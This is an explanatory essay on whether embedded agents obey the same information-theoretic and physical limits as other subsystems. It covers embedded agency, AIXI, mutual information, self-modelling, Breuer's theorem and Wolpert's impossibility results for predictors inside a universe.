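# Do agents obey the same information-theoretic limits as the physical systems they are part of?

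## What does it mean for an agent to be part of the system it acts on?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is something whose actions depend on what it has observed and tend towards some outcome. A person and a parcel-sorting robot are both agents, and perhaps so is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Each is also a physical object, so its memory is an arrangement of its matter, and its computation takes time and energy. An agent is therefore a subsystem, meaning a part of a larger physical system. We mark it off by choosing certain variables, such as the charges in the robot's memory chips and the angles of its joints. The rest of the larger system is its environment.

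Information theory and physics set limits on subsystems in general, including rocks and radios, so agents may obey them too. Unlike a rock, however, an agent observes its environment and acts on what it observes, which lets it create kinds of order that a rock does not. It also faces the difficulty of forming beliefs about a world that contains it. The standard models of rational choice give little help with either point because they leave out the agent's body.

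### Outside the game and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the contrast with two invented characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, in full, and is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, since nothing in the game can change him.

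Emmy is part of the environment she wants to influence. She cannot treat the environment as a function that takes her action as input, because her action is itself a fact about the environment. She is also smaller than the environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

Alexei is a dualistic agent, an idealised agent that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The best-known formal example is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced its history so far and weights each one by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. AIXI considers only computable environments, but no program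 can carry out AIXI's own calculation exactly, so none of those environments could contain AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Nothing in the environment can change AIXI's policy, the rule by which its actions depend on that environment, whereas a power surge can erase a real machine's program. They also examine the most obvious fix, which is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same method as its observations. If an adversary picks the actions, the modified predictor can fail to become certain of a rule as simple as "the next observation repeats the last action". Changing how the predictor normalises its probabilities solves this problem for deterministic environments. They leave open whether the agent would ever produce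 such actions if it chose them itself.

Emmy is an embedded agent: she consists of the same stuff as her environment, runs inside it and is smaller than the whole. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such agents:

- they do not have well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to the environment.

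The features overlap. An agent can improve itself because it is made of parts that it can alter. A large enough environment may contain a second copy of the agent, which makes it unclear where the agent's output ends. For example, if two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, one can reasonably ask whether a decision by the first also controls the second.

The biggest problem for the usual theory is that the agent is smaller than its world. Bayesian learning starts from a list of possible worlds and shifts probability among them as evidence arrives, and many of its guarantees require the true world to be on the list. An agent that cannot store one complete description of its world has no such list. (Whether any part of a system could hold a complete model of the whole, including itself, needs a separate argument.) Demski and Garrabrant themselves note that a small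 agent might know the true laws and starting conditions of its universe but be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them, because it lacks computing power rather than storage.

Mathematical versions of Emmy exist, though each captures only some of the four features. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the environment as one vast computation and the agent as a finite part of it. It uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of the eight cells around it. Its colour two steps ahead also depends on the ring of sixteen cells beyond those. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of it can in principle run any finite agent. A subsystem is a set of cells, and its boundary is the ring of cells through which the rest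 of the grid can affect it.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that when the boundary of such a patch coincides with its input cells, the patch behaves exactly like an ordinary agent in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward), receiving observations and sending out actions. So with a suitable boundary, the dualistic picture can correctly describe what passes between an embedded agent and its surroundings. But it is misleading in allowing the agent unlimited capacity, since the patch has finitely many cells and cannot produce some patterns of behaviour.

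*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and that predict their own next actions together with their next observations. Such an agent can take its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. But the most general version relies on reflective oracles, mathematical devices that answer questions about machines with access to the same device and give random answers where a fixed one would produce a paradox. Agents built on these oracles need unlimited processing power, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, so this version includes the agent in its own model of the world but does not give it the limited resources of a real part of that world.

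### What a memory can know about the weather

To compare an agent with other subsystems, we need a measure of how much information one part of a system can carry about another. Let W be whether it rains tomorrow at a particular place, and suppose that rain and no rain are equally likely. A sensor S reports W but errs 10% of the time, equally often in either direction. A memory M copies the sensor's reading.

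Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty about a variable. Joudeh (2021), in *Information Measures*, introduces it as expected surprise. An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy is the average of this over all outcomes:

H(W) = Σ p(w) log₂(1/p(w)).

If rain and no rain are equally likely, either outcome carries one bit of surprise, so H(W) = 1 bit. In a dry place where it rains one day in ten, rain carries 3.32 bits of surprise and no rain carries 0.15 bits, so H(W), the average surprise, is only 0.469 bits.

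That second figure is also what we need for the sensor. Once the sensor has reported rain, the probability of rain is 90%, and the uncertainty that remains is the uncertainty of a nine-to-one bet, or 0.469 bits. The same holds if it has reported a dry day. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another, so here

I(W;S) = H(W) − H(W|S) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits,

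where H(W|S) stands for the average uncertainty about the weather that is left after reading the sensor. One might have expected 0.9 bits, given that nine readings in ten are right. But a tossed coin would be right half the time while carrying no information about the weather at all, and the user of a real sensor does not know which of its readings are the wrong ones.

If the memory copies the sensor faithfully, it too matches the weather nine times in ten, and I(W;M) is again 0.531 bits. The memory is nevertheless full, because its two states are equally likely and its entropy is therefore one bit. Of that bit, 0.531 bits concern the weather and the other 0.469 come from the sensor's errors. The amount of information a subsystem stores is thus a different quantity from the amount it carries about something else.

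Could a better memory, or some clever program working on its contents, do better than 0.531? The data-processing inequality rules this out: processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with the source. The proof is short. The information that sensor and memory together carry about the weather can be split in two ways,

I(W;S,M) = I(W;S) + I(W;M|S) = I(W;M) + I(W;S|M),

where a term such as I(W;M|S) is the information that M adds about W for someone who already knows S. The memory gets everything it has about the weather from the sensor, so it adds nothing to S, and I(W;M|S) = 0. The last term, I(W;S|M), cannot be negative, because mutual information never is. Hence I(W;M) ≤ I(W;S).

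Copying errors keep the memory below the bound, which a faithful copy would reach. LNTwww's *Exercise 3.15*, part of an online course from the Technical University of Munich, works through an example with 10% errors in the first stage and 20% in the second. The memory is then right if both stages are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Its information about the weather drops to 0.173 bits, and no later processing of the memory alone can recover the rest.

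This argument assumes that the weather affects the memory only through the sensor. If a second sensor of the same quality is added, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the two together carry about 0.74 bits about the weather. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the second sensor gives the weather another path to the memory. The proof uses nothing specific to agents, so it applies equally to a brain, a barometer or a puddle.

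### Five limits in one question

The question of whether agents obey "the same limits" as other subsystems contains at least five separate questions, which may have different answers.

According to *Molecular Electronics*, a system with N accessible states can register at most log₂ N bits, so a two-state memory holds one bit and an eight-state memory holds three. This limit applies whatever the bits represent. If an agent's only sensor delivers 0.531 bits, adding memory does not increase that amount.

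Agents are limited in how well they can predict things they have not observed. Part of this limit follows from the data-processing inequality. If rain is as likely as not and the only evidence is a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, no forecaster can be right about the rain more than 90% of the time. Another part comes from the agent being inside the world it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, while the builders see the map and deliberately build something else. Any map the person publishes will be wrong, however good their instruments are.

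Controlling is different again, because here the agent changes the system. One way to measure control is by how far the agent reduces the entropy of the system's final state, that is, how reliably it brings the system to a particular condition. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* compares a controller that acts without looking (open-loop) with one that measures first (closed-loop), and proves that

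ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy the measuring controller removes, ΔH_open is the most entropy a controller could remove without measuring, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller C. If our sensor monitored a door instead of the weather, its 0.531 bits of information would allow a controller to remove at most 0.531 bits more entropy than ΔH_open.

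The limit on energy begins with Landauer's principle: erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. An agent that wipes a one-bit memory every evening to make room for the next reading releases at least this much heat each time the old reading carried a full bit of information. This is a limit of physics as well as of information theory, and unlike the quantities in the weather example, it depends on temperature.

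Finally, limits on computing restrict what an agent can work out from the information it already has, and how fast. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* puts the limit for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer at about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on roughly 10^31 bits. No agent built so far comes near it. There are also questions that no program can answer in general, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, however much mass or energy is available.

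Each limit may apply to agents in one of three ways. It may hold exactly as it does for any other subsystem, as the data-processing inequality and the cap of log₂ N bits clearly do. It may be tighter for agents. This is most likely for limits on prediction, because an agent's forecast can change what the agent does next and so make the forecast wrong, whereas a barometer's reading doesn't change the weather. Or the limit may have no definite value until someone defines the agent's boundary. For example, if the agent with the one-bit memory has a notebook, the amount it can store depends on whether the notebook counts as part of it.

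## Can one part of a system hold a complete model of the whole?

Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy is too small to store an accurate model of her environment. Whether this is true depends on what the model has to contain. If it has to record every bit of the world as it is now, a simple count of states rules it out in most cases. The count does not rule out a model that contains only the laws by which the world changes, which can be stated very briefly.

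### Counting states

Suppose an agent has m bits and its environment has n bits. The agent has 2^m possible states, while the whole system, including both agent and environment, has 2^(m+n). To hold a complete record of the whole, the agent would need a different state for each state of the whole, but it has too few by a factor of 2^n.

If m = 2 and n = 3, the agent has four states and the whole has 32, so each agent state is compatible with eight states of the whole. The agent can narrow this to two by copying the first two environment bits into its memory. The memory state 01 then means that the environment is either 010 or 011. The agent could record the third bit only by overwriting one of the other two.

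Mutual information gives the same result in bits. An agent of m bits can carry at most m bits of information about its n-bit environment. If all the environment's states are equally likely, at least n − m bits of uncertainty remain, which is one bit here. With a third memory bit, the agent could copy the environment's state in full, leaving no uncertainty. After copying, only eight states of the whole could occur, one for each of the agent's eight states.

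An agent of m bits can therefore hold a complete record of the whole only if the whole has at most 2^m reachable states, meaning states that the whole can actually get into. The argument doesn't depend on observation, goals or choice, so it applies equally to an agent's memory and to a few magnetic grains in a rock.

### The agent's model of itself

In *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that models its environment in every detail must also model itself in every detail. Its self-model would have to be as big as the agent, but "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

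Suppose an agent has m bits of memory and uses k of them to store a model of itself. Those k bits have 2^k states, but a complete model needs a different state for each of the agent's 2^m states. This is possible only if k = m, in which case the model fills the entire memory.

But an agent does not always need a separate copy of its own bits. In the example with two bits and three, the agent's memory was already an exact record of itself, so the shortage came entirely from the environment. A separate self-model matters when the agent has to calculate with it, for instance to work out what it will do tomorrow.

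Many Bayesian guarantees require realizability, which means that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. This requirement fails if the agent's memory is too small to hold an accurate model of the world.

A Bayesian forecaster still has one guarantee, which limits its total surprise, in bits, at what it observes. If it gives a hypothesis h the initial probability π(h), its total surprise will never be more than log₂(1/π(h)) bits greater than that of a forecaster who believed h all along. This is because the Bayesian's probability for any sequence of observations is a weighted sum over hypotheses, and so is at least π(h) times the probability under h. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the Bayesian's total surprise is at most ten bits greater than that of the best hypothesis, however long the sequence is.

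This helps little, though, if even the best hypothesis is wrong. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities for a coin, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and starts out undecided. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail halves them. If the coin is in fact fair, the surplus of heads over tails keeps drifting up and down. Whenever it reaches seven, the odds are 128 to 1, and the agent is more than 99% sure of the two-thirds hypothesis, which is false. Later it will be just as sure of the one-third hypothesis, which is also false, and it will keep switching between the two for ever. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and mistaken conclusions about causes.

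An agent's small size does not by itself show that the truth is missing from its hypotheses, because a hypothesis can be much shorter than the world it describes.

### Laws and source code can fit inside

A part can need a longer description than the whole, because the size of a thing and the length of its description are different quantities. For example, "all the thousand-digit numbers" is a short description of an enormous list, but most of the numbers on that list have no description much shorter than their own thousand digits.

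In the Game of Life, a complete table of the law has 2^9 = 512 one-bit entries, one for each possible arrangement of live and dead cells in a cell and its eight neighbours. The present state of a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes a million bits. A patch of a few thousand cells can therefore store the law that governs the whole grid, including the patch itself, but it can't store an arbitrary state of the grid.

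Can a description also include the thing that holds it? It may seem that a program containing its own source code would have to contain a copy of the code, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this by using one piece of text twice. The following instruction does it in English:

> Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

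Someone who follows the instruction first writes the phrase without quotation marks, which reproduces the first half, and then writes it again with quotation marks, which reproduces the second half. The result is the whole instruction, although the quoted part contains only half of it. A self-printing program, or quine, works the same way. It stores a text, then prints it once as code and once as data.

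A program can do more with its own text than print it. The general result is Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as the program f(e) does. If f turns a text x into the program "print x", then e prints itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton from the same theorem, by letting f turn a description into a procedure for building the machine described.

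*Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) gives a geometrical example by adapting Kleene's proof to square tiles that fit together only in certain ways. Large blocks of these tiles behave like single tiles of the same set, and the computation inside a block can read the program that defines the set. The block therefore contains the rules for the whole tiling, but not the position of every tile.

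These examples show that part of a system can contain an exact description of the whole, but they do not refute the counting argument, because source code stays fixed while the program runs. A quine contains its own text, but not a running record of every change in the computer's memory as the program prints.

So realizability need not fail just because an agent is small. If the world's laws and starting conditions are simple enough, a true hypothesis fits in the agent's memory. The remaining difficulty is computing power, since a classical Bayesian is supposed to know all the consequences of a hypothesis. (Uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs goes by the name of logical uncertainty.)

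### Worlds with few reachable states

Regularities in the environment can make even a running record possible. Suppose the three environment bits in the earlier example are always equal, so the environment is either 000 or 111. One bit of memory is then enough to record it completely, which leaves the agent with a spare bit.

If a world is deterministic and its starting state is known, the number of steps elapsed is enough to specify its entire current state. An agent with a 40-bit clock could therefore specify the state of a million-cell world at each of the first 1.1 trillion steps. To find out the colour of a particular cell, however, the agent would have to run the world's law forward from the start. That takes time and working memory, and the world keeps changing during the computation. An agent's memory can therefore determine a fact that the agent can't use.

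Most practical models leave things out. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, points out that one can predict how a gas will expand without tracking its particles. Li argues that an agent with finite memory, computing power and bandwidth "cannot maintain a bijection with the world", a one-to-one match between its states and the world's. It must treat many detailed states as the same.

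Learning gives an agent another reason to group observations, because it has to meet a situation more than once to learn what usually follows. Li estimates the chance of seeing any raw observation twice in T observations as about 1 − exp(−T²/2X), where X is the number of possible observations. A camera with only 100 on-off pixels has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible images. At one image a second for a century, the chance of a repeat is about four in a trillion if all images are equally likely. Real images are far from equally likely, which makes useful groupings possible. Li also claims that language and logic are physically necessary for any such agent, but this is much less secure than the counting argument because it relies on a postulated bound on the complexity of the agent's internal changes.

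The argument assumes a finite number of states. A reader of Demski and Garrabrant objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, and another replied that real computers have finite memory. Both are right. An endless row of cells, numbered from 1, can contain a complete copy of itself if cell 2k always matches cell k, so that cell 2 matches cell 1, cell 4 matches cell 2, and cell 6 matches cell 3. The odd-numbered cells can contain anything. The even-numbered cells are only part of the row, yet they hold a complete record of it, including themselves. For example, the contents of cell 5 are recorded in cell 10.

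With only eight cells, the scheme breaks down because there is no cell 10. Even in the endless row, cells 6, 12, 24 and so on must all change whenever cell 3 does, so if signals travel at a finite speed, the complete record is never up to date.

### Breuer's theorem on self-measurement

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) shows, without counting bits, that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This more general result covers classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

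An observer's records are part of the observer's own physical state. The restriction of a state of the whole to the observer is what remains when everything outside the observer is ignored. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) gives Breuer's result that an observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole with the same restriction. If two such states differ only in the environment, the observer has the same memories and instrument readings in both.

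This requires at least two possible states of the whole that have the same restriction to the observer. The row of matching cells has no such pair if the observer is the even-numbered cells, because any difference in the other cells also appears in the even-numbered ones. In ordinary environments, the observer's state doesn't reflect every difference elsewhere. For example, an observer who has counted every book in a room has the same memory whether a distant grain of sand lies to the left or to the right.

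Breuer also derives a consequence specific to quantum mechanics: observers cannot measure the EPR (Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen) correlations between themselves and an outside system. For example, two particles can be entangled so that their spins along some axis always agree, or so that they always disagree. In both cases, each particle on its own is up half the time and down the other half. An observer confined to one particle therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in how the spins are related.

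There is some dispute about how widely the quantum version applies. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts the theorem but argues that it does not cover individual quantum events, because an observer's state in a single run differs from the statistical state that describes many runs. According to the paper, this difference could let the observer distinguish some states from inside the system. This dispute does not affect the classical result.

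Breuer's theorem concerns present states. It leaves open whether an observer could work out a complete description of the whole at some earlier moment.

### A computer that simulates its own universe

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that under certain assumptions a computer can hold a complete model of the universe it is part of. His proof assumes a universe that consists of a computer and its environment and changes in discrete steps. The environment has finitely many states, but the computer can extend its memory by any finite amount, as often as it needs to. The laws are deterministic and computable, and the computer can run any program on data it receives from the environment.

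Suppose we want the computer to calculate the state of its entire universe at step t. The universe includes the computer running the simulation, so the simulation must also contain a computer running a simulation, and so on. This regress seems to make the task impossible, and *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) gives it as a reason for concluding that no computer, however powerful, could simulate a universe from within.

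Wolpert removes the regress with Kleene's theorem. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe at step t if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n. Because the laws are computable, some program can calculate g. The theorem then guarantees a program n* whose output, for every w, is

g(t, w, n*).

n* computes what the universe will be like at step t given that the computer started with n*. Like a quine, it has access to its own text, so it doesn't need an endless series of copies. Wolpert also shows that a calculation guaranteed to finish can find n*.

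The answer always arrives after step t. If the computer had finished by then, its memory at step t would contain a description of the environment together with a full copy of the memory's own contents, because the computer keeps its answer once it has halted. The memory's contents would then have to be longer than themselves, which is a contradiction. The argument requires only that the environment have more than one possible state.

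In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer ends up with a complete description of the universe at an earlier step, t. The computer copies the environment's starting state and then only counts until step t, so its own state at that step is easy to describe. It then uses the copy to calculate the environment's state at step t and adds the result to its memory. The memory's old contents remain and serve as their own description, so the enlarged memory describes the whole universe as it was at step t. Wolpert concedes that some might consider this mild cheating, and extends the method so that the computer calculates a series of past states in turn.

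The computer needs more memory for each complete description than it was using at the moment described. A delay alone would not be enough, because an agent with a fixed memory of m bits cannot distinguish 2^(m+n) states, past or present. Wolpert's result is consistent with the counting argument because his computer's memory, unlike Emmy's, can outgrow the environment. He claims only that such a universe is mathematically possible, and does not examine whether our physics allows such a computer. Physical bounds on memory give some reason to doubt that it does.

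A machine with a fixed time limit faces a similar problem. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) argues that no such machine can simulate itself within that limit, because simulating a step takes longer than carrying it out. If every simulated step takes two real ones, a machine that has 1,000 steps can simulate at most its first 500. Some questions can still be answered without simulating every step, such as whether a clock will show noon in an hour. Wolpert built his model of inference devices to address a separate problem, whether a device inside a universe could correctly answer every question about that universe.

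### The big world hypothesis

An agent's memory usually does not outgrow its environment. Reinforcement learning researchers describe this case with the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent can neither observe the world's full state nor store the best response to every situation.

In the model of Lewandowski and colleagues, an agent's memory is limited because the agent is a finite patch of an endless grid, so there is no need to impose an arbitrary limit. A million extra cells would let the patch store more, but it would still be finite. Wolpert makes almost the opposite assumptions, with a finite environment and a computer whose memory can grow.

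The hypothesis changes what counts as good learning. A warehouse robot might have to work in fifty aisles but have enough memory for a detailed map of only one. If it learns one map and then stops, it will do badly in the other forty-nine aisles. It would do better to keep replacing the map as it moves, even though it must relearn an aisle each time it returns. A robot with enough memory for all fifty maps would waste effort by relearning them.

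A very large world may not be big in this sense, because it may have a short description. A Game of Life grid that is white everywhere stays white for ever, so one sentence describes it completely even though it has infinitely many cells. The fifty aisles would also be no problem if they all had the same layout. Whether the hypothesis holds for a given agent therefore depends on how much of the detail in its environment matters to the task, and how much of that detail the agent could reconstruct from a shorter description in the time it has.

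## Can a predictor inside the universe answer every question put to it?

A complete, up-to-date record of the universe rarely fits inside one part of it, but a predictor may not need one. It could work out each answer on request, using only the facts relevant to that question. In the early 1800s the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, later called Laplace's demon, that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle at one moment, and could therefore calculate the entire past and future. If the demon is part of the universe, though, it also has to predict its own answers.

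Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that no predictor inside the universe can answer every question correctly, whatever the laws of physics are. His model of a predictor, the inference device, covers anything in a universe that can take a question and give a yes-or-no answer.

### A forecaster in a universe of four histories

Wolpert starts with a set U of possible histories of a universe. Each history u specifies everything that happens at every time, including in a forecaster's brain or circuits. The laws of physics serve only to determine which histories belong to U.

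An inference device is a pair of functions on these histories. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question put to it. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. Another function, Γ, represents the quantity the question is about, such as tomorrow's weather.

The device infers Γ if it has a reliable setup for each value that Γ can take. That is, for every value γ there must be a setup x such that, in every history u with X(u) = x,

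Y(u) = yes if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

A setup that gives the right answer in 99 histories out of 100 does not count. The following table shows a universe with four histories and one forecaster. The last column, N, gives the opposite of the forecaster's answer.

| History | Question (X) | Weather (Γ) | Answer (Y) | Opposite answer (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it rain? | rain | yes | no |
| b | Will it rain? | dry | no | yes |
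| c | Will it stay dry? | rain | no | yes |
| d | Will it stay dry? | dry | yes | no |

This forecaster infers the weather. In both histories where it is asked "Will it rain?", it answers yes exactly when it rains, and in both where it is asked "Will it stay dry?", it answers yes exactly when the day is dry.

### The question that defeats the demon

The same forecaster does not infer N. To do so, it would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when N is yes. This universe has only two setups, and neither works. With "Will it rain?", the forecaster answers yes in history a, where N is no. With "Will it stay dry?", it answers no in history c, where N is yes.

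More histories or more questions would not help. A suitable setup would have to occur in at least one history, and in that history Y and N would have to be the same. But N is by definition the opposite of Y in every history. So every device, in every universe, has at least one quantity that it does not infer, namely the negation of its own conclusion. (It has no trouble with the other half of the task. If we ask it whether N is no, either answer makes itself true.)

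The demon cannot correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?" The problem does not depend on that wording. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a version that asks only about the state of the universe at a later time. Suppose the laws are deterministic and never turn two different states into the same one, as in classical mechanics, and suppose the demon answers at eleven o'clock. Let V be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the demon answered yes at eleven. The demon is asked whether the universe will be outside V at noon. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside V, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside V, so it is wrong either way.

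The theorem would still apply if Laplace built a second demon for the questions the first cannot answer correctly, and an overseer to send each question to the right demon. Laplace, his demons and the overseer together make up one device with one final answer.

The theorem does not make any fact unknowable to everyone. A bystander who hears the demon's answer at eleven knows at once whether the universe will be outside V at noon. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity with at least three possible values, there is some device that infers it, though no single device can infer every such quantity.

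### Why better physics or a faster computer would not help

The proof uses only the fact that N is the opposite of Y. It does not assume that chaos magnifies small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present, that some outcomes are random (as in the usual reading of quantum theory), or that a computer is too slow to finish in time. It therefore holds in a finite, classical universe without chaos, and for a device that can solve problems no ordinary computer can. It also does not need Breuer's condition that two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state.

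The demon would still fail if it were given the right answer. Wolpert points out that the device's program could already contain the value it has to predict. Suppose the demon holds a note that reads "the universe will be outside V at noon". The note is true only if the demon answers no, and that answer contradicts the note.

Time does not appear in the definition either, so the theorem covers observation and memory as well as prediction. In prediction, the question and answer both come before the event. In observation, the event comes between them, and in memory it comes before both. All three involve a question, an answer and a fact, which X, Y and Γ describe.

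There can be no infallible all-purpose recorder of the past. If we ask the demon today whether the universe's state at noon yesterday was outside the set of states that lead to it saying yes today, it will be wrong, however good its records of yesterday are. By the same argument, there can be no infallible all-purpose measuring instrument.

Wolpert extends the result to a strict form of control. A device controls a quantity if it can force the answer to any yes-or-no question about that quantity to be whichever it chooses, and state that answer correctly. Any device that can do this also infers the quantity, so no device controls its own conclusion in this sense.

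### Popper and MacKay

Philosophers had made similar arguments earlier. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine governed by classical physics could not predict all its own future states, partly because giving it information about itself changes the state the information describes. In 1960 Donald MacKay applied a related idea to people. Suppose a scientist predicts from the state of your brain that you will choose tea. If she tells you and you believe her, your brain is no longer in the state she started from. MacKay concluded that you need not regard her prediction as inevitable, even if your brain is a deterministic machine.

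Wolpert is dismissive of both Popper and MacKay. He calls some of Popper's statements formally meaningless. He argues against MacKay that a predictor can account for the effect of announcing its prediction, just as engineers design controllers that adapt to the results of their own actions.

Which of the two men is right about a particular person depends on how that person responds. If you always drink whatever the scientist announces, she can announce tea and be right, but if you always do the opposite, every announcement she makes to you will be wrong, because your choice is the negation of her announcement, just as N is the negation of Y. The road builders in Demski and Garrabrant's example likewise do the opposite of what the map shows.

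### Two devices that try to predict each other

No device can infer its own answers, and Wolpert proves that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so the choice of setup for one does not restrict the choice for the other.

He illustrates this with a grid in which each cell contains a purple and a yellow particle, each with its spin up or down. A history is a choice of cell. The purple device's setup is the row, and its conclusion is the purple spin, with up meaning yes. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. The devices are distinguishable because every row crosses every column.

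To infer the yellow device, the purple one needs a row in which the two spins always agree, for the question "Is yellow up?", and a row in which they always differ, for "Is yellow down?" The smallest such grid looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | agree | agree |
| **Row 2** | differ | differ |

But now every column contains both a cell where the spins agree and a cell where they differ, so the yellow device lacks the two columns it would need, one where they always agree and one where they always differ. The argument works for any two distinguishable devices, since we can treat their setups as rows and columns.

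Without this condition, two devices can infer each other perfectly, for example when one switch configures both so that their answers always agree when it is up and always differ when it is down. Three devices can each infer the next in a circle even when any two of them are distinguishable, provided that the setups of two restrict the setup of the third.

Wolpert also defines strong inference, which is analogous to a universal computer's ability to run any other computer's programs. A device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and still correctly answer either question about the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. A counting argument proves this for devices with finitely many setups. The inferring device needs at least two setups for each setup of its target, one per question, and two devices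 cannot each have at least twice as many setups as the other. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the rest, a result Wolpert includes in what he jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem".

All these results concern guaranteed correctness. When histories have probabilities, we can also measure how accurately one device infers another. For each of the two questions about the other device's answer, Wolpert subtracts the probability of a wrong answer from the probability of a right one, using the setup that makes this difference largest. The accuracy is the average of the two differences, so a device that is always right scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.

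Two distinguishable devices can both have accuracies as close to 1 as we like. Suppose both devices are in their first setup 94% of the time, and their answers then always agree. The other three combinations of setups each occur 2% of the time, and the answers then always differ. In its first setup, each device correctly reports whether the other's answer is yes 97.9% of the time (94/96). In its second setup, it always correctly reports whether the other's answer is no. The contradiction in the proof arises only in a rare combination of setups.

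A strict limit returns if the setups are statistically independent. When each device has two equally likely setups, Wolpert proves that the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. (His introduction describes this as a result about probabilities of error, but the theorem multiplies accuracies.)

The two-by-two grid gives a quick derivation of the bound. Let p and q be the probabilities that the answers agree in the two cells of row 1, and r and s the probabilities in row 2. The purple device's accuracy is the difference between the average agreement in the two rows, |p + q − r − s|/2. The yellow device's accuracy is the difference between the columns, |p + r − q − s|/2. If a = p − s and b = q − r, these become |a + b|/2 and |a − b|/2, and their sum is the larger of |a| and |b|. Neither can exceed 1, so the two accuracies add up to at most 1, and their product is at most 1/4.

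So if one device is always right about a second, the second can do no better than guess about the first. If they are equally accurate, each is right at most three-quarters of the time, averaged over the two questions. Wolpert notes the resemblance to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also bounds a product, but they are similar only in form because his framework contains no distances or times.

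Using probabilities does not help a device predict its own conclusion. It is always right when asked whether its answer is yes and always wrong when asked whether its answer is no. These results cancel, so its accuracy is exactly 0.

### Does the unanswerable question matter to science?

In an interview for Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that such limits on a predictor inside the universe had "always seemed pretty obvious to me", and he doubted that Laplace would disagree. He allowed that it is often useful to spell out the assumptions behind an idea.

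Aaronson is right that little changes for most of science. The theorem guarantees only one failure, on a question about the device's own answer. An astronomer can still predict eclipses, because the Moon's orbit does not depend on what the astronomer concludes. The demon could even say "no" aloud at eleven o'clock and write the correct answer, "yes", on paper. The written answer would then be the conclusion of a different device, which has its own unanswerable question.

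The theorem gives no reason to think that the laws of physics are beyond discovery. In the proof, the demon gets a question wrong even if it knows every law and the exact present state of the universe. The theorem therefore doesn't support the physicist Philippe Binder's suggestion, in the same article, that researchers looking for unified laws can hope for no more than a "theory of almost everything".

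### Inference or mere correlation?

Wolpert's definition of inference is also very permissive. Suppose a universe has three possible histories, and a device in it has a different setup in each. The device answers yes in history 1 and no in the other two. To ask whether the actual history is number 1, we use the setup from history 1, where yes is correct. To ask about number 2, we use the setup from history 3, where no is correct, and to ask about number 3, we use the setup from history 2, where no is also correct. By Wolpert's definition, the device infers the entire history of its universe, even though it can't infer its own one-bit answer.

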